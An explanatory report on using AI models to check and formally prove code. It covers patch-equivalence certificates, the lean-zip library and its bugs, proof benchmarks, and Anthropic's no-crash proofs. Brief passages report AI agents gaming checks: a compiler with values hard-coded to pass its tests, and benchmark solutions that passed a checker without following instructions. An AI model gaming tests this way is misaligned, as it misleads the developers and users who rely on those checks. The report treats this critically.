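One of the bugs is in Django, a web framework written in Python. Django printed two-digit years wrongly for years before 1000, and two patches proposed these replacements:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

Python's built-in function format would turn the year 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 divides 476 by 100 and prints the remainder, which is also "76". When the assistant reasoned freely, it concluded from this that the patches were equivalent.

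With the template, it looked up the definition of format and found that the same file defines a function of that name on line 340. Python searches the file before its built-in functions, so patch 1 calls Django's version, which expects a date. That function receives the number 476 and stops with an error when it tries to read the number's day. The test for early years therefore passes with patch 2 and fails with patch 1. The wrong answer came from guessing what a function does from its name, as in the Google study's example of has_value and IsEmpty.

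### Results on patches, questions and bugs

Ugare and Chandra collected 170 pairs of patches that different coding agents had written for the same bugs. They chose difficult pairs, including many that look alike even though only one patch passes the tests. The model was Claude Opus 4.5. The sizes of the two groups below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Free reasoning | With the template |
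|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 170 pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Correct on the 100 equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct on the 70 non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The template nearly halved the errors, from 37 to 19. Mistakes on equivalent pairs fell from 22 to 7, but mistakes on non-equivalent pairs fell only from 15 to 12, which could be chance. So the template mainly stopped the model from reporting differences that don't matter, and did little to reduce wrong approvals, which are usually the more serious mistake.

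In another experiment, the model compared 200 patches from a coding agent, half of them correct, with the developers' fix. Because that fix passes the tests, the model only had to decide whether the agent's patch passes them too. Opus 4.5 was right 86.0% of the time when it saw just the bug description and the two patches. Exploring the repository raised that only to 87.0%, but exploring it with the template, which specified what to look for, raised it to 93.0%. The smaller Sonnet 4.5 improved from 84.5% to 91.5% with the template.

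Ugare and Chandra traced the remaining errors to three causes. In some cases the model assumed what a function does without following the code, although the template told it to follow the code. In others the source code of an outside library wasn't available, and the model guessed its behavior from names. The model also sometimes noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that no test would reveal it.

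The gains on other tasks were less consistent. On RubberDuckBench, a set of 15 questions about real code, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but Sonnet 4.5's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. One question was whether a check for an empty directory name is necessary. Opus traced five functions, found a way for the name to be empty and confidently answered yes, but it had missed that later code already handles an empty name. Ugare and Chandra note that a longer chain of reasoning can make a wrong answer more confident.

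In the fault-finding task, the model saw a failing test and had to locate the faulty lines. Opus 4.5 found them all within five guesses for 43 of 90 Java bugs with the template and 39 without it. Sonnet 4.5 did so for 27 with the template and 28 without it. The template seems to help most when the failure shows up far from its cause. For example, one program called itself endlessly until it crashed. When reasoning freely, the model blamed the function that crashed, but with the template it traced the problem to an earlier line that had overwritten a stored value.

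### Why accuracy is not precision

A reviewer who receives the verdict "equivalent" needs to know how often such verdicts are true, which is their precision. This depends on how many equivalent pairs there were to begin with. On the 170 hard pairs, the model with the template approved 93.0% of the equivalent pairs and 17.1% of the others. If a share b of all pairs is equivalent, then

precision = 0.930b / (0.930b + 0.171(1 − b)).

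For 1,000 pairs, this gives:

| Equivalent pairs | Rightly approved | Wrongly approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 837 | 17 | 98% |
| 500 | 465 | 86 | 84% |
| 200 | 186 | 137 | 58% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, two in five of its approvals are false. It is right about 85% of the time overall because most pairs are different and it usually recognises them. A team whose coding agent rarely fails is near the top of the table, while a training run in which a weak model makes many attempts at hard bugs is near the bottom. False approvals are especially harmful in training because they reward the weak model for bad patches.

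These rates come from deliberately difficult pairs, so they should be better on ordinary ones. For the 200 patches compared with the developers' fix, there were 14 errors, so precision was between 88% and 100%, depending on how many of the errors were wrong approvals. Half of those patches were correct, and precision would again be lower in a batch with a smaller share of correct patches.

### A certificate that no machine checks

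Nothing checks a completed template the way the validator checks a proof in proof-carrying code. The first error Ugare and Chandra list is skipped traces, although they write that the assistant "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". In the Django example, the assistant could have entered "format is Python's built-in function" as a premise, and the certificate would still have looked complete.

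The template does give the reader a list of places to look. A reader who doubts the Django verdict can settle the matter in a minute by opening the file at line 340. Verdicts of "not equivalent" are generally easy to confirm, because the template requires a named test whose result differs, and anyone can run it. A verdict of "equivalent" rests on the claim that no such test exists. To confirm it, the reader has to follow every trace or run the whole test suite, which makes the certificate unnecessary.

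The Meta study scored only final answers, and its authors acknowledge that a correct answer can rest on flawed reasoning. This may be common. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, asked six models whether C and C++ functions contained memory errors. The models had to record which memory each function allocates, frees and uses along each path, and a program compared the records with the code. It found missing or invented variables and operations behind 51% of the correct verdicts and 48% of the wrong ones, so a correct verdict was no sign of sound reasoning. In one record, Sonnet 5 listed a pointer as null, used it in the next step, and still reported that the function uses no null pointer. The program's checks are strict, though, and some of these flaws would probably not mislead a reader.

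Hu and colleagues also planted errors in the records and compared the program with three language models acting as judges. The program caught every step that referred to an execution path the record had never declared. GPT-4.1 caught 68–75% of these errors, depending on the type of defect, and DeepSeek-V3 caught 42–64%. Mistral Large caught almost all of them, but it raised false alarms on up to 26% of the records with other errors. Unsupported assumptions, such as the one about format, have no mechanical test. GPT-4.1 found at most 47% of those, while Mistral Large found at least 90%. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

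Even a certificate with no false steps might not cover everything in a patch. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a study of coding agents' reasoning, correcting the agents' faulty claims repaired only 22 of 188 failed attempts. Some of the other defects were in changes the agents had never discussed.

### Agentic Interpretation: a program that enforces the rules

The system that He and colleagues presented in October 2026 lies between an unchecked template and a formal proof. The model still chooses what to investigate and proposes entries for the certificate. A surrounding program, called the harness, determines whether to admit each entry, rates the strength of its evidence, and checks whether the entries so far permit a verdict.

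An entry with only prose ranks below the cited and reproduced evidence described earlier. The harness blocks a verdict accepting a patch if any entry predicts a failing test or a required analysis is missing. The model must also argue for the opposite verdict and account for tests it hasn't traced.

The harness never deletes an admitted entry, so anyone can later recompute the decision from the certificate without the model. But if no code has been run, recomputing it confirms only that the model followed the rules. The false premise about format would pass if the model cited the line that calls the function.

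He and colleagues used newer models to compare their system with Meta's template and a plain agent. The task was to predict whether a patch passes its tests, without seeing a correct fix. Half the patches in each set were good, and the code was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, first on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live and, after the slash, on 200 from DeepSWE.

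| Model | Plain agent | Meta's template | Agentic Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.5% / 65.5% | 68.8% / 69.0% | 70.8% / 71.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.7% / 48.5% | 53.1% / 49.5% | 63.0% / 50.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.7% / 47.5% | 51.6% / 48.0% | 60.9% / 49.3% |

Meta's template made little difference here, and on the first set all three models did slightly worse with it. The new system clearly helped the two weaker models on that set. For Opus 4.8, He and colleagues claim no effect. They ran the plain agent and Meta's template only once each, so small differences mean little. They were also testing a rival to their own method. Still, about 69% is far below the 93% that the older Opus 4.5 reached in Meta's study. That model could compare each patch with a correct fix, and it may have seen some of the bugs in training.

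The reported scores also allow an estimate of precision, the share of approvals that were correct. On SWE-bench-Live, Opus 4.8 with Meta's template rejected only 28 of the 64 bad patches and wrongly rejected four good ones. If missing verdicts count as errors, 60 of its 96 approvals were correct, or 63%. With Agentic Interpretation, precision was about 66%. With either method, a person would still need to run the tests before relying on an approval.

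Two other methods of judging patches without running them also fall well short of certainty. Gerek and colleagues had one model write a checklist for each task and another score the patches against it. Good patches outranked bad ones for the same task about 83% of the time. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a model trained to explore the repository and judge patches, which scored 81 out of 100 on a similar measure. The best of four general models, including GPT-5.4, scored about five points lower. These methods are accurate enough to help choose among several attempts, but not to justify accepting a single patch without reading it.

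The results are much stronger when the harness can run code. In this part of the study, GLM-5 investigated 592 warnings from two automatic bug finders for Java. The warnings were about null pointers and about files or other resources that a program fails to close. For each warning, the model tried to write a small program that triggers the fault, and the harness ran it. The harness accepted a crash only if the error arose at exactly the line in the warning. For an unclosed resource, a file handle opened at that line had to still be open when the program ended.

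GLM-5 confirmed 293 of the 475 null-pointer warnings in this way and 62 of the 117 resource warnings. The same model with an ordinary command line confirmed 253 and 58, at more than twice the cost per warning. In a test on 142 pairs of methods, each pairing a method known to be faulty with its repaired version, the harness accepted a demonstration for every faulty method and for none of the repaired ones, although the model tried to demonstrate a fault in 138 of the repaired methods. One of the harness's checks would have accepted two fake crashes that the researchers wrote by hand, but no model produced such a fake.

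Demonstrating a fault settles that it exists, but people still have to decide whether real callers could trigger it. They also have to deal with the other 237 warnings, because failing to demonstrate a fault doesn't prove there isn't one.

### Do structured explanations save reviewers time?

Nobody appears to have timed reviewers with and without a certificate like Meta's. Ugare and Chandra say they designed the certificate to be easier to check by hand than a full log of the assistant's work, but they didn't test this on people.

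A related experiment gives little reason to expect a large saving in reviewers' time. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people decide whether to accept nine small Python changes, with advice from GPT-4o. Some advice was only a recommendation, some included reasons, and some also linked each reason to highlighted lines of code. Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 for the recommendation alone to 3.99 for the fullest version, but review time didn't change significantly. The study measured how often people agreed with the AI but not how often they were right, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

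Explanations help more when they make an answer easier to verify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 research review by Fok and Weld, which found that people with AI help rarely outperformed both people alone and the AI alone unless the explanation helped them verify the answer.

Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, tested explanations that a machine had verified. In their system, a model writes a C program and statements about what it does. A tool then checks each statement on a version of the program in which every loop runs at most five times, and the statements that pass appear as comments in the code. Crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about such programs, and those who saw the comments were more accurate on eight of the ten and generally faster. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, 100% answered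 correctly with the comments and 40% without, but those with the comments took 96 seconds instead of 82.

However, Wu and colleagues had built each question around one of the verified statements, so the comments practically contained the answers. No group saw unverified comments. The experiment therefore shows that relevant, true comments help people understand code, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the checking.

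## lean-zip: a compression library proved correct by AI and then tested for bugs

Programmers can largely avoid needing a separate formal model by writing the program in Lean. A Lean program is a mathematical definition, so programmers can prove theorems about the program itself, and Lean's small kernel checks the proofs. In early 2026 Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, rewrote the C compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompression restores the original data. In April a large bug hunt in the new library, lean-zip, found two bugs, neither covered by the proofs.

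### How Claude wrote the library and its proof

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the project. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described it in the essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude had no special training in theorem proving and no specially built tools. It first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, which passed the C library's existing tests. The theorems and their proofs came next. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves like the readable one, was unfinished when the essay appeared on 28 February.

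CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April. Going by those dates, Claude proved the main theorem within about ten days. De Moura reports "minimal human guidance" but doesn't say how many hours Morrison spent.

At the core of zlib is a method called DEFLATE, which shrinks data in two steps. It replaces a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy, such as "go back 300 bytes and copy 20". It then encodes the result with Huffman codes, which give frequent symbols short bit patterns. The decompressor has to undo both steps exactly. Write C(d, ℓ) for the result of compressing the data d at compression level ℓ, and D for decompression. The main theorem is:

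for all data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every level ℓ: D(C(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

Here "ok" means the decompressor returns a result, not an error. The limit of 2³⁰ bytes is one gibibyte, about 1.07 billion bytes. Claude proved the same property for raw DEFLATE and gzip, which packages the compressed data differently.

The size limit comes from how Claude wrote the proof, not from compression itself. The proof used "fuel", a counter that decreases at each step so that a function is sure to stop, and the limit ensures that the counter doesn't run out before the function has finished its work. De Moura expected limits of this kind to disappear as models improve. By June, slides from the Lean team showed a newer version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such a maximum also protects against "zip bombs", small files that expand until they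 fill a computer's memory.

### What the theorem leaves open

The following pair of functions satisfies the same theorem:

C(d, ℓ) = d
D(x) = ok(x)

This "compressor" returns its input unchanged, so D(C(d, ℓ)) = D(d) = ok(d), and the proof takes one line. Proving this property therefore doesn't show that lean-zip makes data smaller.

No one could prove that the output is always smaller than the input. If decompression restores every input, two different inputs can never have the same compressed form. There are 256ⁿ files of n bytes but only (256ⁿ − 1)/255 shorter ones, so some files cannot shrink. A provable claim would have to be weaker, for example that the output is never more than a few bytes longer than the input. A compressor can also follow the published format, DEFLATE, without shrinking anything, because the format allows it to store data unchanged.

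The round-trip theorem also doesn't show that other programs can read lean-zip's files. If Claude had misread the standard and swapped two codes in both the compressor and the decompressor, the mistakes would cancel out and the theorem would still hold, but no other program could open the result. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't make, so the decompressor could reject every ordinary gzip file or decompress it incorrectly.

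The project seems to rely on tests to check output size and agreement with the published format. Its proofs cover the round trips and some components, such as Huffman codes and a checksum, but neither de Moura's essay nor the project's own description, *lean-zip*, mentions a theorem about either property. De Moura writes that passing zlib's tests confirmed "behavioral equivalence", but tests can confirm this only for the inputs they contain.

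To benefit from the proof, a user also has to call the functions it covers. The package includes both the new code and an interface to the original C library. The examples in its description call `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`.

### 105 million attempts to break it

In April 2026 the programmer Kiran Gopinathan tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Before the test, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan removed the interface to the C library, and also the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on compression and on several kinds of compressed files and archives. It used tools that detect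 illegal memory access and added 48 hand-written files based on known attacks on zlib.

After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found four inputs that crashed the program, but no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip. The lack of memory errors has little to do with the round-trip theorem. Lean itself requires either a proof or a run-time check that an array index is in range, so a Lean program without any theorems would have much the same protection. The theorem rules out a different kind of error, in which data is changed by being compressed and then decompressed. A search for crashes would mostly miss such errors.

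One of the two bugs let an attacker crash the program (a denial of service). A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file. The ordinary unzip tool compares this number with the actual size of the archive, but lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser.

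The other bug was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. It was in Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, since it needs some space for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible n:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

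The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Every version of Lean up to that time had this bug, and a fix was pending when the report came out. A 156-byte archive could trigger it through the same unchecked size field. One comparison in the parser would therefore have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, though other Lean programs would have remained vulnerable to the runtime bug.

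### Do the bugs count against the proof?

Programmers who discussed the report online disagreed about its title. Critics said it implied that a proof was wrong, when none was. Every theorem will still hold unchanged once the developers repair the runtime and the parser. Some compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file the suite never covered.

Defenders of the title argued from the user's point of view. They said that people run the whole program, including its runtime, and that an attacker doesn't care which parts have been proved correct. If software is advertised as verified, they argued, its users will expect it not to crash on a malicious file.

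Each side is right about a different claim about the code. Testing found no exception to the claim that decompression restores what lean-zip compressed. The claim that lean-zip can safely open an archive from a stranger was false, and nobody had proved it. Gopinathan agrees that both bugs lay outside the proofs and calls the absence of others the remarkable result. The report compares this to an earlier test of C compilers, which found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end.

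The runtime bug is the more worrying of the two because all Lean programs share that part of the trusted base. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another such flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings.

### De Moura's case for proof over reading

De Moura sees the project as evidence that proof can take over work that people now do by reading code. As AI writes more code, people read it less carefully. Reviewers also miss serious errors, such as the Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, which went unnoticed through two years of code review. Testing can miss errors too, because code can pass a known set of tests and fail on everything else. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, which contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. Someone who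 wanted to plant a bug could study the tests and write one they don't catch.

A proof covers every input, and a specification defines what "correct" means independently of the model that wrote the code. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura imagines people writing down precisely what they want and AI producing both the code and the proof.

The argument is strong only for code that a good theorem covers. In Heartbleed, OpenSSL used the length given in an incoming message without checking it, and sent back memory from beyond the message's real end. lean-zip's archive parser had a similar bug in its handling of the size field, although the library's makers presented it as a model of verified software. A proof would have exposed the bug only if someone had thought to state a theorem about the parser.

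De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". This is true once the theorem is fixed, but a program can easily satisfy a weak theorem, as the compressor that changes nothing does. Like Kleppmann, de Moura expects the hard work to move to the specifications, and somebody would still have to check that these are strong enough and cover the code an attacker can reach.

### Letting agents optimise code under a proof

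A slow program S that is obviously correct can serve as a specification. An agent writes a faster program F and proves that F(x) = S(x) for every input x. Any theorem about the results of S then also holds for F, and people need to read only S. De Moura recommends this approach, and the unfinished last step of lean-zip follows it. The agent can rewrite F any number of times, because the checker rejects any version that returns a different result.

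The choice of property matters because an agent told to make lean-zip faster while preserving only the round trip could switch to the compressor that changes nothing. Requiring the same output as the readable version prevents this, but it also rules out better compression. A compromise is to keep the decompressor D fixed and accept any new compressor C′ for which D(C′(d, ℓ)) = ok(d). Agents could then try any compression method that meets this condition, and measuring the files would show whether they became smaller.

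The ImperialViolet blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a project inspired by lean-zip. Its author wrote a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Several language models could prove in about 20 minutes that its decoding tables are always well formed, for example that no entry points outside the table. An optimised decoder relies on such facts in its inner loop. The models first had to rewrite some of the code in a style that makes proofs easier.

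The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one. The author then tried letting models freely optimise machine-level code, with a proof that the result matches the Lean version. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor the models could make it work for larger ones.

Verified code can be fast. According to the slides from Lean, a verified library called SampCert generates one kind of privacy-protecting random noise more than twice as fast as a comparable library. SampCert uses its own translator instead of Lean's compiler, so users must trust that translator.

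### How often models can write code with proofs

De Moura's plan requires models that can reliably prove what people specify, and in 2025 they rarely could. Several benchmarks measure this ability. Verina has 189 small Lean tasks, and its proof test asks the model to prove that a given program meets a given specification. *VeriContest* (2026) includes the same kind of test for about 1,000 competition problems in Rust. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which covers 77 classical algorithms, the model receives only the specification and must also write the program. CLEVER starts from a description in English. The model writes a specification, proves it equivalent to a hidden reference, and then writes a program and proves it correct.

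Scores have risen steeply in 2026. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained specifically for such proofs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) ran general models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on CLEVER. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026) translated the VeriContest problems into Lean and had Opus 5.5 prove them. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (*Eureka*, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download.

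| Date | Test | What the model received | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Verina, best early result | specification and program | 4.9% |
| 2025 | CLEVER, original study | English description | 1 of 161 |
| February 2026 | *AlgoVeri*, in Lean | specification | 7.8% |
| March 2026 | Verina, *Goedel-Code-Prover* | specification and program | 68.8% |
| May 2026 | CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | English description | 59 of 161 |
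| October 2026 | VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues | specification and program | all 1,007 |
| November 2026 | Verina, *Eureka* | specification and program | 188 of 189 |
| November 2026 | AlgoVeri, *Eureka* | specification | all 77 |

Eureka proved every Verina task except one, whose theorem is false because its specification lacks a necessary condition. Eureka proved that this theorem is false. Including failed attempts, the average cost was about 6 cents for a Verina task and 9 cents for an AlgoVeri task. A VeriContest proof typically took Opus 5.5 three minutes and cost $1.20.

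The rise is due partly to better models and partly to more attempts. In May, each model in *VeriContest* had a single attempt, and the best one wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but acceptable proofs for only 13.82%. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed up to 40 official checks, with unlimited practice in between. They also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original proof task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts, though it may have seen the published proofs in training.

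A checker can also accept the proof for a program that isn't what the task asked for. In *AlgoVeri*, one model's score in the language Dafny fell by about 15% after a filter removed solutions that passed the checker without following the instructions. Eureka's perfect score is a count of accepted proofs, with no such filter reported.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presented EasyProver, a system that had settled every task in Verina and AlgoVeri. For a harder test, the researchers had models write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated these into Lean, and had a model write statements about them. The translations keep details of real machines, such as integers that can overflow. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of those about special cases, but only 31.0%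 of those that fully described what a function requires and returns.

These programs resemble the ones in VeriContest, where Opus 5.5 proved everything and finished nine out of ten proofs in under nine minutes, so the time limit is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower score. The specifications may matter more, because a model wrote them and some of the unproved ones may be false, whereas experts had reviewed VeriContest's. The two studies also used different models and tools, so the comparison is only rough.

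Most of these tasks involve a single function or a short program, whereas lean-zip took hundreds of sessions. Larger projects provide some evidence. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three real codebases, produced with almost no human work, and bugs found in a drone's autopilot. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company sells verification, say they don't yet know how much of their result carries over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

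Even experts' specifications can be wrong. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". These errors explain much of the low CLEVER score in the table. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks when it could prove its programs against its own specifications, counting only specifications that the agents judged to be valid readings of the description.

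While trying to prove programs correct, Claude noticed a fault in 44 of the 81 entries that had a wrong specification or helper definition. For another 34, it wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification.

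## Anthropic and Theorem: proofs that code from 123 libraries does not crash

Claude could prove theorems about lean-zip directly because it had written the library in Lean. Most existing software is in other languages, and much of the code that opens files and messages from strangers is in C. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that code from existing open-source libraries does not crash, without having to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for proofs.

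Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by the company's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact claim proved: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is narrower than proving that code is free of bugs, which Anthropic's article calls for in its opening. Claude proved the claim for 239 entry points, small test programs that each call part of a library. The 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

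### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzz test for a C library is usually a single function. This invented one tests a library that reads documents:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Document *doc = parse(data, size);
    if (doc == NULL) return 0;          /* not a valid document */
    assert(depth(doc) <= MAX_DEPTH);
    free_document(doc);
    return 0;
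}
```

The fuzzer only detects problems such as a crash or an access to memory outside a buffer, and it has no list of right answers for this function. The "assert" line adds a condition that the programmer expects to hold, and the program stops with an error if it doesn't.

Let P be the compiled program that contains this test, the library and everything else they use. The corresponding theorem is:

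for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB: every run of P on d ends with a normal exit.

The test and the theorem concern the same program and the same kinds of failure. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test can show that a failing input exists, while a proof makes a statement about all inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The theorem also rules out endless loops, but it doesn't limit how long a run may take.

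According to the Russian technology news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), the project automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

In many AI-written proofs, the model chooses its own theorem and can choose an easy one. Using existing tests avoids this problem because the test already determines which functions to call and what counts as failure. This resembles Necula's proof-carrying code, where the code's consumer sets the safety policy.

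However, a theorem covers only what its test checks. The example above shows that reading a document never crashes and never produces one that is too deeply nested, but the theorem would still hold if the library returned the wrong text. A more ambitious test might read a document, write it out, read it again and assert that both readings agree, and its theorem would then cover that too.

### Why the proofs are about machine instructions

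The project's theorems concern compiled code for RISC-V, an open design for processors. To see what this involves, take the function read_at, which returns the character at position index of a buffer x unless index is at least len. A RISC-V compiler could translate it like this, with x, len and index in the registers a0, a1 and a2:

```
      bge  a2, a1, out    # if index >= len, jump to "out"
      add  a0, a0, a2     # a0 becomes the address x + index
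      lbu  a0, 0(a0)      # load the byte at that address
      ret
out:  li   a0, 0
      ret
```

A formal model of the processor has a rule for each kind of instruction. The rule for "add" sets one register to the sum of two others, modulo 2⁶⁴. The rule for "lbu" copies a byte from memory, or ends the run with a fault if the program can't access that address. The model doesn't have to define what a C data type or a C++ template means.

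This means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. If a compiler bug produces instructions that can crash, the proof will fail because it is about those instructions. The C standard also leaves some results undefined, such as index + 1 when the sum is too large for a signed integer, so two compilers may treat the same line differently. The compiled program contains the choice that one compiler made, so a proof about that program doesn't need to assume one.

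The approach also covers code that the library's developers didn't write. The project's programs are static binaries, so each contains a copy of all the library code it uses, including the standard C library. A proof about the whole binary has to deal with errors in that code too. One of the two bugs in lean-zip was in the Lean runtime, which no theorem covered. A machine-level proof would have had to include the runtime, and if the theorem had covered the archive parser, the attempt would have failed at the overflow.

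The program depends on Linux to read input and obtain memory, but Linux is not part of the binary, so the theorem also needs a model of how Linux responds to these requests. The specification must also define memory errors, because in a binary, a read one byte past a buffer is just a read from another address, which may well be valid.

A proof about machine code applies to one binary. If the developers change a line, or someone compiles the same source with another compiler or for another processor, the instructions differ and the old proof no longer covers them. Such proofs are practical only if producing a new one takes little work.

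### 180 million lines of proof

The proofs have to cover all inputs without testing each one, and loops are the main difficulty. Suppose a loop reads the bytes of the input in order, with i counting from 0. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here it could be "0 ≤ i ≤ size, and the address register holds the start of the data plus i". This is true before the first pass, because i is 0. The loop continues only while i < size, so if the invariant is true before a pass, the read is inside the buffer and the invariant is true again after i increases by 1. It is therefore true on every pass, however long the input is.

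A real library has many loops, and the invariant for one often depends on facts about another. All of this takes a great deal of text. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total in the title, and dividing it by 239 yields about 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET mentions about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof for each instruction. (Keles puts the project's output at a billion lines, without explaining the difference.)

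Human experts wrote far shorter proofs but took far longer to write them. The kernel seL4, which took 20 person-years, has 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for the compiler CompCert. Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier reduces the work by using automatic solvers to find many of the proof steps. When the solvers get stuck, programmers still have to supply hints such as invariants, and few are trained to do so.

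Anthropic said that its work took a few weeks. If all fifteen people who signed the article had worked on nothing else for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, not counting any earlier work on the tools and the machine model. But the seL4 figure is for a proof that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. The people who wrote that proof also had to invent many of their methods.

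The cost has dropped recently largely because models can now manage a whole proof. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, another formal-methods company, divides such work into five tasks: thinking through the concepts, expressing them in the proof language, breaking large properties into manageable ones, proving those, and finding out why the checker rejected something. The author first tried models built to prove individual theorems, which helped with only one of the five tasks. A proof of several hundred thousand lines depends mostly on dividing the problem well, so it needs a model that can also do the other tasks.

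People don't have to read the 180 million lines, because the kernel checks them. The length matters mainly for computing costs, which recur whenever a library changes and its proof needs repair.

### The bugs that came to light

An attempt to prove a false theorem often reveals why it is false. For read_at, the proof would get stuck at the load instruction because nothing excludes a negative index. That missing condition shows where the bug is.

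OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Some were logic errors, and others allowed certain inputs to overflow a buffer. One of the overflows was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents, and is listed as CVE-2026-56132 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

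A bug can survive this much fuzzing if very few inputs trigger it. If a program fails only when a four-byte number in the input has one particular value, a random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure. With random inputs, the 106 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip would have had about a 2.4% chance of finding it. Good fuzzers do better than chance because they track which parts of the program each input reaches and vary the inputs that reach new parts. They still struggle when a failure needs several unusual conditions at once. A proof doesn't need to find the inputs that cause rare failures, because the theorem covers rare cases as well as common ones.

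Outsiders can confirm the bugs more easily than the rest of the result. Keles trusts a bug report more readily than an announcement that a system is formally verified, because a person can read the report and reproduce the failure. In a related case, the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note in *The proof is in the spec* that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

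When Claude repaired a library before proving the theorem, the proof applies to the repaired version. People who use the library benefit only after its maintainers accept the change and the new version reaches them. A version of libexpat that rejected every document would also satisfy the theorem, so the maintainers have to check that the repair preserves useful behaviour by reading the change, running the library's ordinary tests, or both.

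### One property for many programs

"Does not crash" suits proof on this scale because it means the same thing for an XML parser, an image decoder and a font library. People can write the definition and the models of the processor and Linux once, then use them for every program. For each new program, they only need to look at the fuzz test, which is often a page of code or less.

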